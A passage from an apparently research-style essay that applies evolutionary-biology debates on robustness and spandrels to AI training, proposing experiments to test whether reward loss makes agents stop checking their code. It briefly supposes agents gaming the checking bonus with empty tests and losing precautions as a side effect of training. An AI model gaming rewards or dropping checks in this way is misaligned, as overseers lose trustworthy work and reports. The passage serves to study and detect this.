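By this standard, the direction of selection is fairly robust. A heritable behaviour that lowers reward and has no compensating benefit tends to become rarer whether a process copies agents in proportion to their scores, copies the best of ten, or adjusts the probabilities in one network. The speed of the decline is not robust because it depends heavily on the copying or update rule. Nor is the claim that competition for publications ruins research methods, which fails once effort helps labs to publish.

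Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share assumptions. All three versions of the laboratory model treat hypotheses as either true or false and all new findings as equally valuable, so their agreement cannot show that these simplifications are harmless. Orzack and Sober (1993) criticised Levins's account in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. A reply, *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, defends robustness as close to confirmation in that field. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* reads Levins as never having meant robustness to guarantee that a result is true.

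### Losses that selection did not cause

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused biologists of explaining almost every feature of an organism as selected for its usefulness. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit them beautifully, but the spandrels exist because a dome on arches has to have them.

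Gould and Lewontin apply the same reasoning to the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, whose ancestors had longer ones. A museum label suggested that the animal used them to help itself get up. They do not doubt that it used its front legs for something, but think the legs probably shrank as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. In that case, there was no selection against long front legs. Biologists can test this explanation by comparing how the proportions of related animals change with size.

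An AI system could lose a precaution because the precaution shares parameters with another behaviour that training changes. For example, a network that engineers train to ask users fewer unnecessary questions may also test its code less, even if testing has no effect on its score. Someone who knew that tests take time might wrongly conclude that training had selected against testing because it was slow.

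Gould and Lewontin mainly object that "plausible stories can always be told" and that biologists often accept one without trying to refute it. They describe a study by David Barash, who placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. Before the eggs were laid, the returning males attacked the stuffed bird and, less often, their own mates. On two later occasions they were much less aggressive. Barash argued that this was because a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. But by the later tests each male had already seen the stuffed bird and may have recognised it. Showing it to other males for the first time after laying would have distinguished between the two explanations.

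The replication rate in the 2016 model is an even clearer warning. The modellers had written every rule of the simulation themselves, but they still attributed the rise in the rate to selection when it came from a coding error and a boundary at zero.

### Paying back the cost

Levins thought models should be judged by whether they generate good, testable hypotheses. The population model generates one that developers could test on a real system. If checking declines because it lowers an agent's reward, then giving agents that check extra reward equal to what they lose by checking should stop the decline.

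Engineers would first measure the cost by running the same saved agents on the same tasks with and without the check. Suppose they find the 5 per cent of the coding example, 95 tasks a day instead of 100. They would then make several identical copies of a population in which half the agents check, and add a different payment to the scores of checking agents in each. For a process that copies agents in proportion to their scores, the model predicts these shares after 20 rounds:

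| Payment for checking, in tasks per day | Predicted share that check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% |

Engineers should write down their predictions before the experiment and run each version several times. If there are a thousand agents and a random draw weighted by score fills each place in the next round, chance alone typically moves the share of agents with the behaviour by about seven percentage points in 20 rounds.

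If checking falls to about 26 per cent when agents lose reward for it but stays near 50 per cent when that loss is offset, the lost reward caused the decline. This result does not show that the agents lacked intent, because an agent deliberately pursuing a high score would also have less reason to skip the check once the loss was offset. Distinguishing selection from deliberate score-seeking requires other experiments, such as falsely announcing a bonus.

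If the added reward for checking slows the decline in checks without stopping it, the reward agents lose by checking may have been underestimated, the scoring may miss some checks, or something else may also be reducing them. Comparing copies with their originals helps to distinguish these explanations. If agents that check still leave fewer copies than the others, the added reward is too small. If they leave as many copies but those copies check less, the remaining loss happens in copying or training.

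If checking declines as fast with a bonus for it as without one, and the bonus was actually added to the scores, then lost reward is not the main cause. Engineers should look for changes in instructions, modifications that break the check, or training on other behaviours that affects it. A large enough bonus might still preserve checking, but it would offset the decline without removing its cause.

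Checking might also stay common without any added reward. The forecast would then have failed, perhaps because checking brings a benefit that the short measurement missed or because copies do not reliably inherit the behaviour. If the added reward makes checking rise well above 50 per cent, either it exceeds the reward lost by checking or agents have found an easier way to collect it, such as running an empty test. To detect empty tests, engineers need to count both the checks and the faults they find.

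The test needs more care when training adjusts a single network. Group Relative Policy Optimization divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. If the attempts in a group differ only in whether they check, a bonus of 0.049 for a check that lowers the reward by 0.05 would not reduce the pressure against checking at all. Engineers could use an update rule without this division, or try a range of bonuses and find the one at which the trend reverses.

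An ordinary policy gradient is biased towards common behaviours, so rare checks can decline even when the reward for checking is exactly right. Starting with checks in half the attempts avoids this bias at first, but random shifts in how often checks occur can bring it back as training continues.

Once the share of agents that check has held steady for some time, engineers can withdraw the extra reward for checking from the same population. If the measured loss of reward caused the earlier decline, the share should fall from 50 to about 26 per cent over the next 20 rounds.
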